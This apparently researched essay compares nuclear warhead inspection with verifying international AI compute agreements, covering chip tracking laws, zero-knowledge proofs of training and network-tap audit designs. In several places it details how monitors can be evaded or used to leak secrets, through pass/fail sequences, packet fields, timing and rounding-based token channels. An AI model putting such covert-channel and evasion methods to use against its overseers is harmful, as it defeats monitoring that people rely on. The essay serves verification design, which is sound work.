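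China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It also cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to TRT World (2025). The regulator's statement described no test of an H20. Chinese officials may also have wanted to steer buyers towards domestic chips, so the summons is weak evidence about the chip itself.

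Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposed adding kill switches in future. Reber argued that attackers could exploit any built-in control and called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". His main historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Security researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted monitoring software if customers knew about it and had agreed to it.

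Nvidia's denial couldn't settle whether its chips had hidden functions, because nobody can prove from the outside that a chip has none. To provide more convincing evidence, Nvidia would have had to show its designs to a government that wants its own companies to compete with Nvidia.

Reber's case against kill switches only partly applies to a treaty. Both states would know about a treaty mechanism, so it wouldn't be a secret backdoor. But the Clipper Chip's access system was public too, and it still had flaws. If one authority held the key that licensed every chip, anyone who stole it could defeat the whole system. A mechanism the customer can switch off would avoid this danger, but it would be useless against a host who wanted to cheat.

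### Tracking becomes a condition of sale

The tracking proposals that worried the Chinese regulator advanced over the next year. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

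The Chip Security Act is looser than the tracking requirement that news reports often describe. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill doesn't make companies install location tracking or remote shutdown, and Commerce could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

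The bill would give Commerce one year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, instead of the 180 days in the original version. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. The objection is reasonable, though Commerce could fix the problem in its rules.

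By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. Eastland reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to include it in the annual defence act, and that congressional leaders had made only minimal changes. The defence act has passed every year for half a century.

The industry's position changed over the same period. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

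By December 2025, Nvidia had developed an optional software update that could show which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia said the software contained no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was offering the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of Hopper and newer systems.

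On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make some overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Sixteen months earlier Reber had defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers consented to it, but some customers now have to consent if they want the chips.

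### Can a treaty reuse an export-control mechanism?

A location check works the same way whether it enforces an export ban or a treaty, but its purpose affects whether China could accept it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman describes the bill as part of "winning the AI Arms Race", and another supporter says it would help deny adversaries computing power. A Chinese engineer asked to certify the same mechanism for a treaty would find these statements hard to ignore.

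China would also have reason to expect the mechanism's functions to expand. The Chip Security Act would help locate diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This plan makes the Chinese regulator's concern about future chips more plausible, though it doesn't show that the H20 contained a kill switch. If the manufacturer can update the firmware, approving a location check gives China little protection against a later licence requirement.

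The information would also be one-sided. The bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman suggests that such records could help verify a later treaty. They would help American inspectors compile a list of chips abroad, but they would give Chinese inspectors no information about chips inside the United States.

Still, export controls could help a treaty. They give Nvidia a commercial reason to develop location checks and install them widely. Smugglers will try to defeat these checks, so engineers may learn about weaknesses before a treaty depends on the checks. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also suggests that better chip security could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, though China could not expect the same benefit.

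The best way to reuse this work would be to build a separate device for treaty monitoring with the same engineering. It could measure distance the same way, but with keys that both states control and no connection to the export-control system. If one chip served both purposes, the Chinese host would have to trust that Washington wasn't using the treaty's data to enforce its export rules.

### Inspectors in private factories

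Arms control offers better precedents for private industry than the warhead laboratories do. Under the INF Treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes this arrangement. Watching the gate revealed much less about production than an inspection inside would have. Inspectors could also watch the exits of a chip factory, but an accelerator is far easier to hide in a truck than a missile.

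The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further into commercial industry. It opens plants that make or use certain chemicals to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), even if the plants' products are ordinary. The Convention covers phosgene, a former chemical weapon that manufacturers use to make plastics, as well as sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI with sarin, arguing that AI is harder to inspect because the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Phosgene also has both civilian and military uses, and the more important difference is that a chemist can identify it in a sample, whereas no comparable test identifies a prohibited training run.

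The Convention also has a procedure for protecting secrets, called managed access. It applies most fully to challenge inspections, which one member requests when it suspects another of a violation. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps the rest of a product's recipe secret, much as an information barrier would. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in some other way.

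OPCW inspectors bring their own approved instruments, which the host may examine when they arrive. American law also forbids them to take samples out of the country for analysis, just as a warhead's host would keep a used detector on its own site. Chemical companies have lived with inspections for nearly thirty years, which suggests they find the risk to their secrets tolerable. The evidence for managed access in a serious dispute is much weaker, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

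The IAEA has dealt with a closer equivalent to chip secrets in commercial enrichment plants. These plants use centrifuges to increase the share of uranium-235, and their owners guard the centrifuge designs for both commercial and security reasons. An inspector can learn a lot without seeing inside a centrifuge, because uranium doesn't disappear. If F is the mass of uranium going in and the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste are x, y and z, the mass of the product is

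P = F(x − z)/(y − z).

An enrichment plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, and leaves waste at 0.25% should produce about 123 kilograms at 4%. Inspectors weigh and sample the containers to check that the amounts agree.

This balance would miss uranium the owner brought in secretly, so inspectors also need to see the centrifuge halls. In the early 1980s the countries with commercial centrifuge plants agreed to allow a limited number of short-notice visits a year. Inspectors could enter the halls within about two hours of asking and look for altered pipework, but they couldn't examine the centrifuges' internal design. A data centre's owner could agree to similar visits, in which inspectors would check serial numbers, cables and seals with the screens turned off.

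Baker finds that negotiators of nuclear inspections reached agreements despite pressure to protect commercial secrets and their countries' industrial competitiveness. He expects the secrecy problem for AI to be manageable too, once inspectors have secure ways to check chips. The nuclear record supports him on physical access, but the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

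Staffing could be a bigger problem for trade secrets in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had spent years inside one company's data centres could easily take a job with a competitor. Restricting where inspectors can work afterwards would help but would also make them harder to recruit.

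Private manufacture weakens the warhead precedent but doesn't rule out inspections, since chemical and nuclear companies already accept them. Those companies' experience is most useful for counting chips, checking seals and visiting data centres. It is much less useful for mechanisms inside an accelerator, because inspectors at chemical and nuclear plants don't rely on the company's product for information about itself. IAEA inspectors do sometimes use a plant's own scales, but they can check them with a known weight. The nearest equivalent for an accelerator is a calculation with a known answer. A chip with a hidden switch could pass that test every time, so passing wouldn't show that its other reports are accurate.

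## Can a device guard software and data as it guarded a warhead's design?

A warhead detector had to protect only one secret, which Kütt and Glaser describe as the amounts and configuration of the nuclear materials inside the warhead. A device that monitors a data centre tenant's computations may be exposed to all of the tenant's secrets.

### Several secrets instead of one

A warhead's design stays the same for decades, and a good detector can reveal it from outside. But a state that learned the design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, factories and specialists to build the weapon.

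A thief who copies a model's weights can use them immediately. But stolen weights lose value as developers release better models, whereas a leaked warhead design matters for as long as the weapon is in service.

Algorithms may be even harder to protect. A better training method can fit into a few lines of code, and a competitor who learns it can use it in every later model. User data raises a different problem because it belongs to third parties, such as patients or business customers, who haven't signed the agreement.

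The inspector may have secrets too. For example, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). A host that knew the test in advance could also train its model to pass. Warhead inspectors didn't need to hide their thresholds, because both sides had agreed on them.

### How long would a leak take?

If a secret contains S bits and a device leaks r bits per second, the whole secret escapes after

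t = S / r.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at about 810 gigabytes, so one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is a realistic size for a large model. The sizes of the algorithm and the user's file below are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
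|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| Algorithm described in 1,000 characters | 8,000 bits | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| One user's file of 1 megabyte | 8 million bits | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
| Model weights of 1 terabyte | 8 trillion bits | 254,000 years | 254 years | 93 days |

A host can therefore protect its weights fairly well by limiting how fast data can leave, even if it doesn't fully trust the monitoring device. But the limit has to apply to the whole data centre. If 10,000 monitors each leaked a different part of the file at 1,000 bits per second, together they would leak all the weights in about nine days.

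The same limit does almost nothing to protect a key. A key is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted file, but such a thief gains as much from four minutes of leaking the key at one bit per second as from 254 years of leaking the file at 1,000 bits per second. The host can keep its keys away from the monitor and change them often, but it can't protect an algorithm by changing it once a competitor has learned it.

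Even a device that gives only yes-or-no answers can leak a key. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that an inspector who supplied a warhead detector could program it to send a message through its sequence of passes and fails. With 25 warheads, the message could be at most 25 bits long. If 10,000 chips each gave one answer a day, they could leak 39 256-bit keys a day, but leaking the model's weights at that rate would take about two million years.

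Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the host withhold the results until it has taken the inspector's device apart and is satisfied with what it finds. This would be a good safeguard for occasional inspections, but far too slow and wasteful for monitors that run all year.

The acceptable leak rate depends on the secret, so an agreement would need different limits for different secrets. A rate of 1,000 bits per second might be acceptable for a device that handles only weights, but one bit per second would be too much for a device that can read keys.

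### Is it a warhead, or was it a crime?

Philippe, Barak and Glaser reduce warhead inspection to convincing someone that "this object is a nuclear weapon" without revealing anything else. The object is in the room, so an inspector who gets an odd reading can ask for another or come back the next year with a better detector.

An AI agreement is more likely to raise questions such as whether a chip took part in a prohibited training run last March. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computation, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no physical traces. A monitor therefore has to collect the evidence while the chip is running. If the monitor was switched off in March, inspecting the chip later cannot replace the missing record.

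Whether the training was legal may also depend on what the model was trained to do. Suppose an agreement forbids training a model to design pathogens. The chips would do the same kind of arithmetic for a model that designs vaccines, so counting operations wouldn't distinguish the two, and someone would have to judge the content of the data.

That is a serious obstacle for automatic proofs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that rely on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement, a physical experiment or the web. It proves, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, that no method can verify every such computation without revealing anything beyond the result's correctness, however much extra computing time both sides have. Such verification becomes possible if the source signs each answer. For a rule about pathogens, both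 sides would have to find judges they trust, and the host would still have to reveal its secret data to them.

A classifier, a program that flags forbidden content, could replace the judges. The host could then prove that the classifier had flagged less than an agreed share of the host's training data. But a host with a copy of the classifier can rewrite forbidden data until the classifier stops flagging it. A limit on the number of operations avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it where it would serve the agreement's purpose.

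### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented such proofs in the 1980s. In the definition that Philippe, Barak and Glaser use for physical objects, X and X′ are any two secrets that make the statement true, and Y is what the inspector observes. The proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if

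p(Y | X) = p(Y | X′),

so that the observation looks the same for every genuine warhead, whatever its design. The inspector may still learn something from the answer itself, as in the simulated inspection with cobalt and yttrium, where the word "Valid" was enough to identify the isotope.

In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed using this idea to do without most of the information barrier, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a volume of workshop papers, explains it with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles, X, without revealing X. She prepares two buckets, each with 100 − X marbles. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the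 cups match, he finds 100 in both, whatever X is. If they differ, Alice has at best an even chance of passing each round, so Bob catches her within five rounds about 97% of the time.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, turned this into an inspection:

1. The two sides start with one warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, perhaps taken from a missile the inspector picked.
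2. The host prepares sets of detectors in private. Each detector is a vial in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and it contains no electronics. The host exposes each set to neutrons until it holds the negative of the warhead's image.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set goes behind which warhead, including the reference.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds more bubbles to the detectors behind it.
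5. Both sides count the bubbles.

If Rᵢ is the number of bubbles that the reference warhead would produce in detector i, and Wᵢ is the number from the inspected warhead, the total is

(N − Rᵢ) + Wᵢ,

where N is a number that both sides agreed on in advance. When the warheads are identical, every detector shows about N and the secret image cancels out. Random variation in the counts gives nothing away either, because with careful preparation its size also depends only on N.

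Suppose N is 1,200 and the reference would produce 700 bubbles in one detector, so the host preloads 500. A genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200, give or take 35. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles brings it to 1,300, which is hard to explain by chance.

The host could preload the negative of the fake instead, but it can't control which warhead the inspector tests against that negative. If one of 25 inspected warheads is a fake with its own matching negative, Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculate a 96% chance of catching it. The mismatch may also reveal part of the design, which should discourage cheating. But an honest host can expose the same secrets by misaligning a detector.

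Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used seven detectors to test the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover. A matching pattern gave results consistent with random variation around N. They clearly detected three of four altered patterns. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. They recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for alterations that small.

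The method has another weakness. In its original form, it responds to how well a material blocks fast neutrons, not to which isotopes the material contains (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*). A host could therefore try replacing weapons-grade plutonium with something less valuable. Using neutrons of several energies would help.

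### Hiding a warhead behind a foil

Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT addressed the isotope problem in their 2016 paper *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Their method sends a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs photons at characteristic energies, so the beam comes out weaker at those energies. The beam then hits a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining photons and re-emits them towards the detectors.

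The inspector sees a peak for each isotope. In simplified form, its height is

h = f(X) · e^(−μD),

where D is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, X is the amount in the foil, f(X) is the foil's response, and μ describes how strongly the isotope absorbs the beam. A single peak can't reveal both unknowns, because a thick warhead with one foil can give the same height as a thin warhead with another. But if both sides keep the same foil for the reference warhead and the inspected one, any difference between the peaks must come from the warheads.

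MIT News reported that in simulations, two 21-second measurements would catch a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. Kemp said that an object that could fool the system would be harder to build than a real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method in the laboratory, using plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic as the "warhead" and lead as the fake. They could tell the two apart with high confidence.

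The inspector sees the masked spectrum rather than just a yes or no, so Vavrek and colleagues say the method isn't strictly zero-knowledge. They think the host could make it secure enough, for example by adding plates of warhead material in secret amounts. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) later showed that a related method using neutrons was feasible.

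Like other template systems, these methods need a genuine reference item. Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to find one, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how the host handles its stockpile.

### Proving how a model was trained

The digital version replaces the beam and detector with a mathematical proof. The host runs a program on its secret data and proves that the program gave a certain result. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for training a deep-learning model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given output, proofs that each training step followed the rules, and proofs of some property of the training. One type of proof shows that a finished model performs as well as claimed on inputs the auditor chose. It takes little computation, and the amount doesn't rise with the length of training. But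 it doesn't show whether the training complied with a treaty, since a model can perform well after illegal training.

Proofs of the training itself have required too much computation for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the computation used for training. The proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round their results, so earlier systems proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had done. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs hide the data and the model but usually not the training process, which is often a trade secret.

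Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could overcome all three problems for large models:

1. Before training, the host publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes its training procedure, data and starting weights without revealing them.
2. The inspector picks random examples from the committed data. The host performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
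3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Taps on the network cables separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The inspector picks random steps to check. The host reruns each one from stored weights and proves that selected values match the earlier hashes.
5. Each proof also updates a running count of operations, which must stay below the agreed limit.

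The proof uses sampling instead of repeating the whole calculation. For each large multiplication in a step, the inspector checks 4,605 randomly chosen results. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most about 10⁻²⁰. The program that checks the calculations is public, but the description of the model stays private.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the host's costs would rise by 2–10% for a $100 million training run. Most of the increase comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time they repeat a calculation. The researchers measured this part of the increase on eight H100s with a model of 7 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1. They expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips.

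The low cost depends on checking very little. Proving one full step would take 1,024 accelerators about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead suggest a $326,000 mixture of checks. It includes 10,000 cheaper checks that each cover only one operation, but only ten that cover a full step. If 1% of the steps were false, those ten would have about a 10% chance of including a false one. A thousand full-step checks would almost certainly include one, but they would cost $14 million.

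A thousand checks across 100,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of including one particular bad step. That one step could be enough if the host used it to swap in weights it had secretly trained elsewhere.

The design looks better for enforcing a limit on computation, because a host would have to cheat on a large scale to exceed it. If the host trained on twice as much data as it had declared, half the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would expose it 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000–25,000. They expect rules about the content of the data to need far more checks.

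Nobody has built the whole system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. They say nobody has done this for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic, and that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or models that use only some of their weights for each word. These gaps are large because many leading models depend on at least one of these techniques.

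Ordinary hardware faults could also cause trouble, because a host could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults. A training run the size of Llama 3.1's might have 100 to 1,000 undetected errors.

### One name, different guarantees

The physical and digital methods both rely on random choices that the host can't predict, but they remove the need for different kinds of trust. The bubble detectors were meant to work without trusted electronics. The training proof needs trusted electronics because mathematics can show that a set of records is consistent, but not that the records describe what the chips did. The network taps are there to prevent a host from inventing a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place.

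The taps bring back the old problem of authentication and certification. In the strongest version of the design, the inspector owns the taps. The taps would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and they wouldn't see traffic between chips inside the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't solve the problem of a tap that is compromised or cooperates with the host. So a "zero-knowledge" proof of training still needs a device that both sides trust, though its job is much simpler than judging the training itself.

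Some writers use the term even more loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system reads sensitive data and reports only a harmless result. This is an information barrier with an AI model inside, not a mathematical proof. Both sides would have to trust the model, and the host would have to be sure that nobody could trick it into revealing the data.

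Neither kind of proof covers what the host does not declare, such as a warhead in a bunker or a training run in another data centre.

### Records can be fixed, but warheads can't

AI inspectors do have one large advantage. Once a host has committed to a hash of its model's weights, it can keep the file secret for years and still prove that not a single bit has changed. (For a short secret, such as a brief algorithm, the host has to mix in random data before hashing, or an inspector could try guesses until one matched.)

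*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without revealing sensitive details. The prototype would stop a host from secretly changing its declarations, but it handles only records about warheads. A warhead itself cannot be hashed, so someone still has to take a measurement to check that the object in the container matches its record.

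Most of what an inspector needs to check about a training run is already in the form of records. Someone with the committed data, code and weights can repeat part of the run and see whether it gives the committed result, but a warhead inspector can't rebuild a warhead from its blueprint to see whether it matches. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to the further training of an existing model. In its design, the proof fails if the host uses unapproved data, skips an update or exceeds an agreed quota. The inspector sees only hashes and whether the host complied.

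Software can also carry out inspections in place of a person. Harack points out that both sides can read every byte of an inspection program and check that it keeps nothing it doesn't need, whereas a human inspector can't forget what she has seen. The British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a small version of this, in which the participants inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The hardware protection used in such demonstrations is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but Harack wouldn't rely on it to stop a determined great power.

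Limiting a device to a one-word answer does not protect keys and short algorithms tightly enough, and rules about the meaning of data need a judge to apply them. But an AI inspector checking a limit on computation could get better evidence than any warhead inspector has had, as long as something both sides trust recorded the computation when it happened.

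## Can verification work without a chip that both sides trust?

Even a mathematical proof of training needs network taps that both sides trust, and the weapons laboratories never found a proven way to establish such trust for much simpler devices. Naci Cankaya, who led the work on the traffic-recording gateway, thinks AI researchers should mostly stop trying to build mutually trusted electronics. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an alternative. It argues that nuclear researchers spent three decades on such electronics and failed at anything beyond very minimal chips, and it quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

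That reading of the record is a little harsh. The Trilateral Initiative, for example, ended for political reasons before its engineers had settled authentication. That nobody has succeeded so far doesn't prove that it can't be done. But the practical advice is still sound, because an AI agreement would need far more complicated electronics than a warhead detector, and would probably need them sooner.

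### Glass instead of silicon

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors. The two sides share only parts that contain no computer logic, so there is nowhere to hide a switch. The most important shared part is the optical splitter, which copies the signal in one optical fibre into two. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. This is why the design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter".

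A splitter lets both sides watch the same signal without relying on each other's equipment. The other shared parts are data diodes, which let light through in only one direction, and enclosures that block stray signals. If checking a part means destroying it, either side should be able to replace it on very short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

The design also separates recording from checking. Very simple devices record all the traffic, and more powerful computers later examine a small random sample of it in a sealed room.

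### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose China monitors an American data centre, and a hospital sends a request there to summarise a patient's notes.

The request arrives over an optical fibre. A splitter copies it to a Chinese network tap inside the building, while the original continues to the American servers. The tap receives the patient's notes, but it can send data to Beijing only over a fibre that the Americans monitor. The Americans could hide the request from the tap only if they had another connection to the servers, so guards and inspectors have to make sure there isn't one.

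The tap cuts the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and calculates a hash of each group. It doesn't interpret the contents and can't run new programs, so it gives American hackers very little to attack. Cankaya suggests in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such a tap could be simple enough to inspect physically. The tap sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a secret message. Instead, each side notes when it receives each hash.

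Another splitter gives the Americans a copy of the outgoing hash, which they compare with the one they calculate from their own record of the traffic. A hash has only one correct value, so the tap can't put a message in it without the Americans noticing. This is an advantage over a warhead detector's yes-or-no display, which an inspector could program to spell out a message.

The tap might still hide a message in the timing or other properties of its light. An American relay therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and forwards the hashes in batches or at random times. Because the relay could alter a hash, another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output to the Chinese equipment.

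The summary returns to the hospital over the same monitored link. The Americans could hide the results of secret work in this traffic, because packets contain fields that the sender can fill with almost any number. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, a device overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side supplies a number, and the device writes 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. If the American number is 0110 and the Chinese number is 1010, the result is 1100. Each side must commit to its number before either reveals one, so neither can steer the result.

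The Americans keep the full traffic and write a manifest listing the hashes that belong to each piece of work. China keeps only the hashes, though it could still recover a very short text by hashing guesses until one matched. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, China could easily try them all, so each hash has to cover at least ten or so tokens.

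Weeks later, China picks some hashes at random, including those for the hospital's request. This challenge enters the audit room through a data diode, so no secrets can leave through it. The Americans must supply the traffic that matches the hashes. If they have deleted it or supply something else, they fail the audit outright.

The audit room is inside the American data centre and has no outside connections except monitored fibres. It contains at least three small clusters of computers, built from different suppliers' parts. The United States, China and a third party each have one they trust. Every cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and then reruns the hospital's request through the model.

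This requires fast accelerators, which China may have to buy from a company it doesn't trust. A small Chinese processor therefore sends the accelerator the request but not the summary that the Americans say the model produced. A rigged accelerator can't copy a summary it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation to produce a matching one.

If the results match, the clusters check whether the agreement permits this model and this use. They compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless all three agree. China learns whether the hashes it chose passed, or which ones look suspicious, but it never receives the notes or the model's weights. The Chinese cluster will have processed the notes and the weights, so the Americans would want it to stay in the room, like a warhead detector after its first measurement.

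Requiring the two clusters to agree protects American secrets, but it also lets the American cluster block a guilty verdict. Cankaya would treat any disagreement as grounds for investigation. China could make its cluster disagree on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so the two sides would need to limit how often disagreements may happen. Computer faults can also cause disagreements, and Cankaya leaves open how investigators would tell a fault from a violation.

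### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) had already proposed separating the recording from the audit. In its design, narrow-purpose devices in the host's data centre produce the hashes. The host later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Software there checks the data without showing it to either side.

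They would prefer a recording device that both sides can verify, perhaps one made jointly in an older chip factory. If no single device is good enough, they suggest installing two or three independently designed ones that must produce the same hashes, which is close to Cankaya's approach. They also describe a second way to produce the commitments, using security features already in some AI chips. If both methods ran at once, a cheating host would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

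The main difference is where the secrets are held. A neutral data centre gives guards one place to protect, but it brings several countries' secrets together, and everyone has to trust its hardware. Cankaya's proposal keeps the data on the host's site, so not even encrypted copies leave. However, this could require hundreds of audit rooms, each of which could leak. A state with military models would probably still find Cankaya's proposal easier to accept.

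### What survives from the warhead designs

These proposals keep more of the warhead verification work than Cankaya's criticism of it suggests. A fused piece of glass, like the two-layer circuit boards in VNIITF's Trusted Processor, lets an inspector see everything that matters. The audit room is an information barrier with a one-word output, and Cankaya cites two American warhead systems as precedents for it. The idea that each side should have its own equipment also appeared in Sandia's barrier.

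The biggest change is that no single processor has to pass both authentication and certification. China authenticates its own tap, and the Americans only have to control what leaves it. The old question of who has the device last still partly applies, because the tap sits in an American building. Guards have to replace the joint custody used for a warhead detector.

The designs also drop the practice of erasing secrets after each measurement. The AVNG could erase a reading once its lamps had shown the result, but an AI host has to keep its traffic, or be able to reproduce it exactly, for as long as the inspector may ask for it. Inspectors can therefore re-examine old records with better software, but the large archive is also a target for thieves.

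### How much could a cheating host get out?

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Some parts are further along. Researchers at Rice University turned a commercial network switch into a device that cleans packets at full speed, but they assumed its owner could trust it. A treaty version would probably need the same functions wired into a simpler chip, which nobody has done.

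The biggest known leak comes from rounding. AI chips round their results as they go, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Differences like this occasionally change which token a model outputs. An auditor who accepts them as innocent gives the host some freedom to choose tokens that encode a hidden message.

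Tests by other researchers on a 30-billion-parameter model suggest that checks could limit the message to about 0.1 bits per token, out of a possible 17. Even at that rate, 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second.

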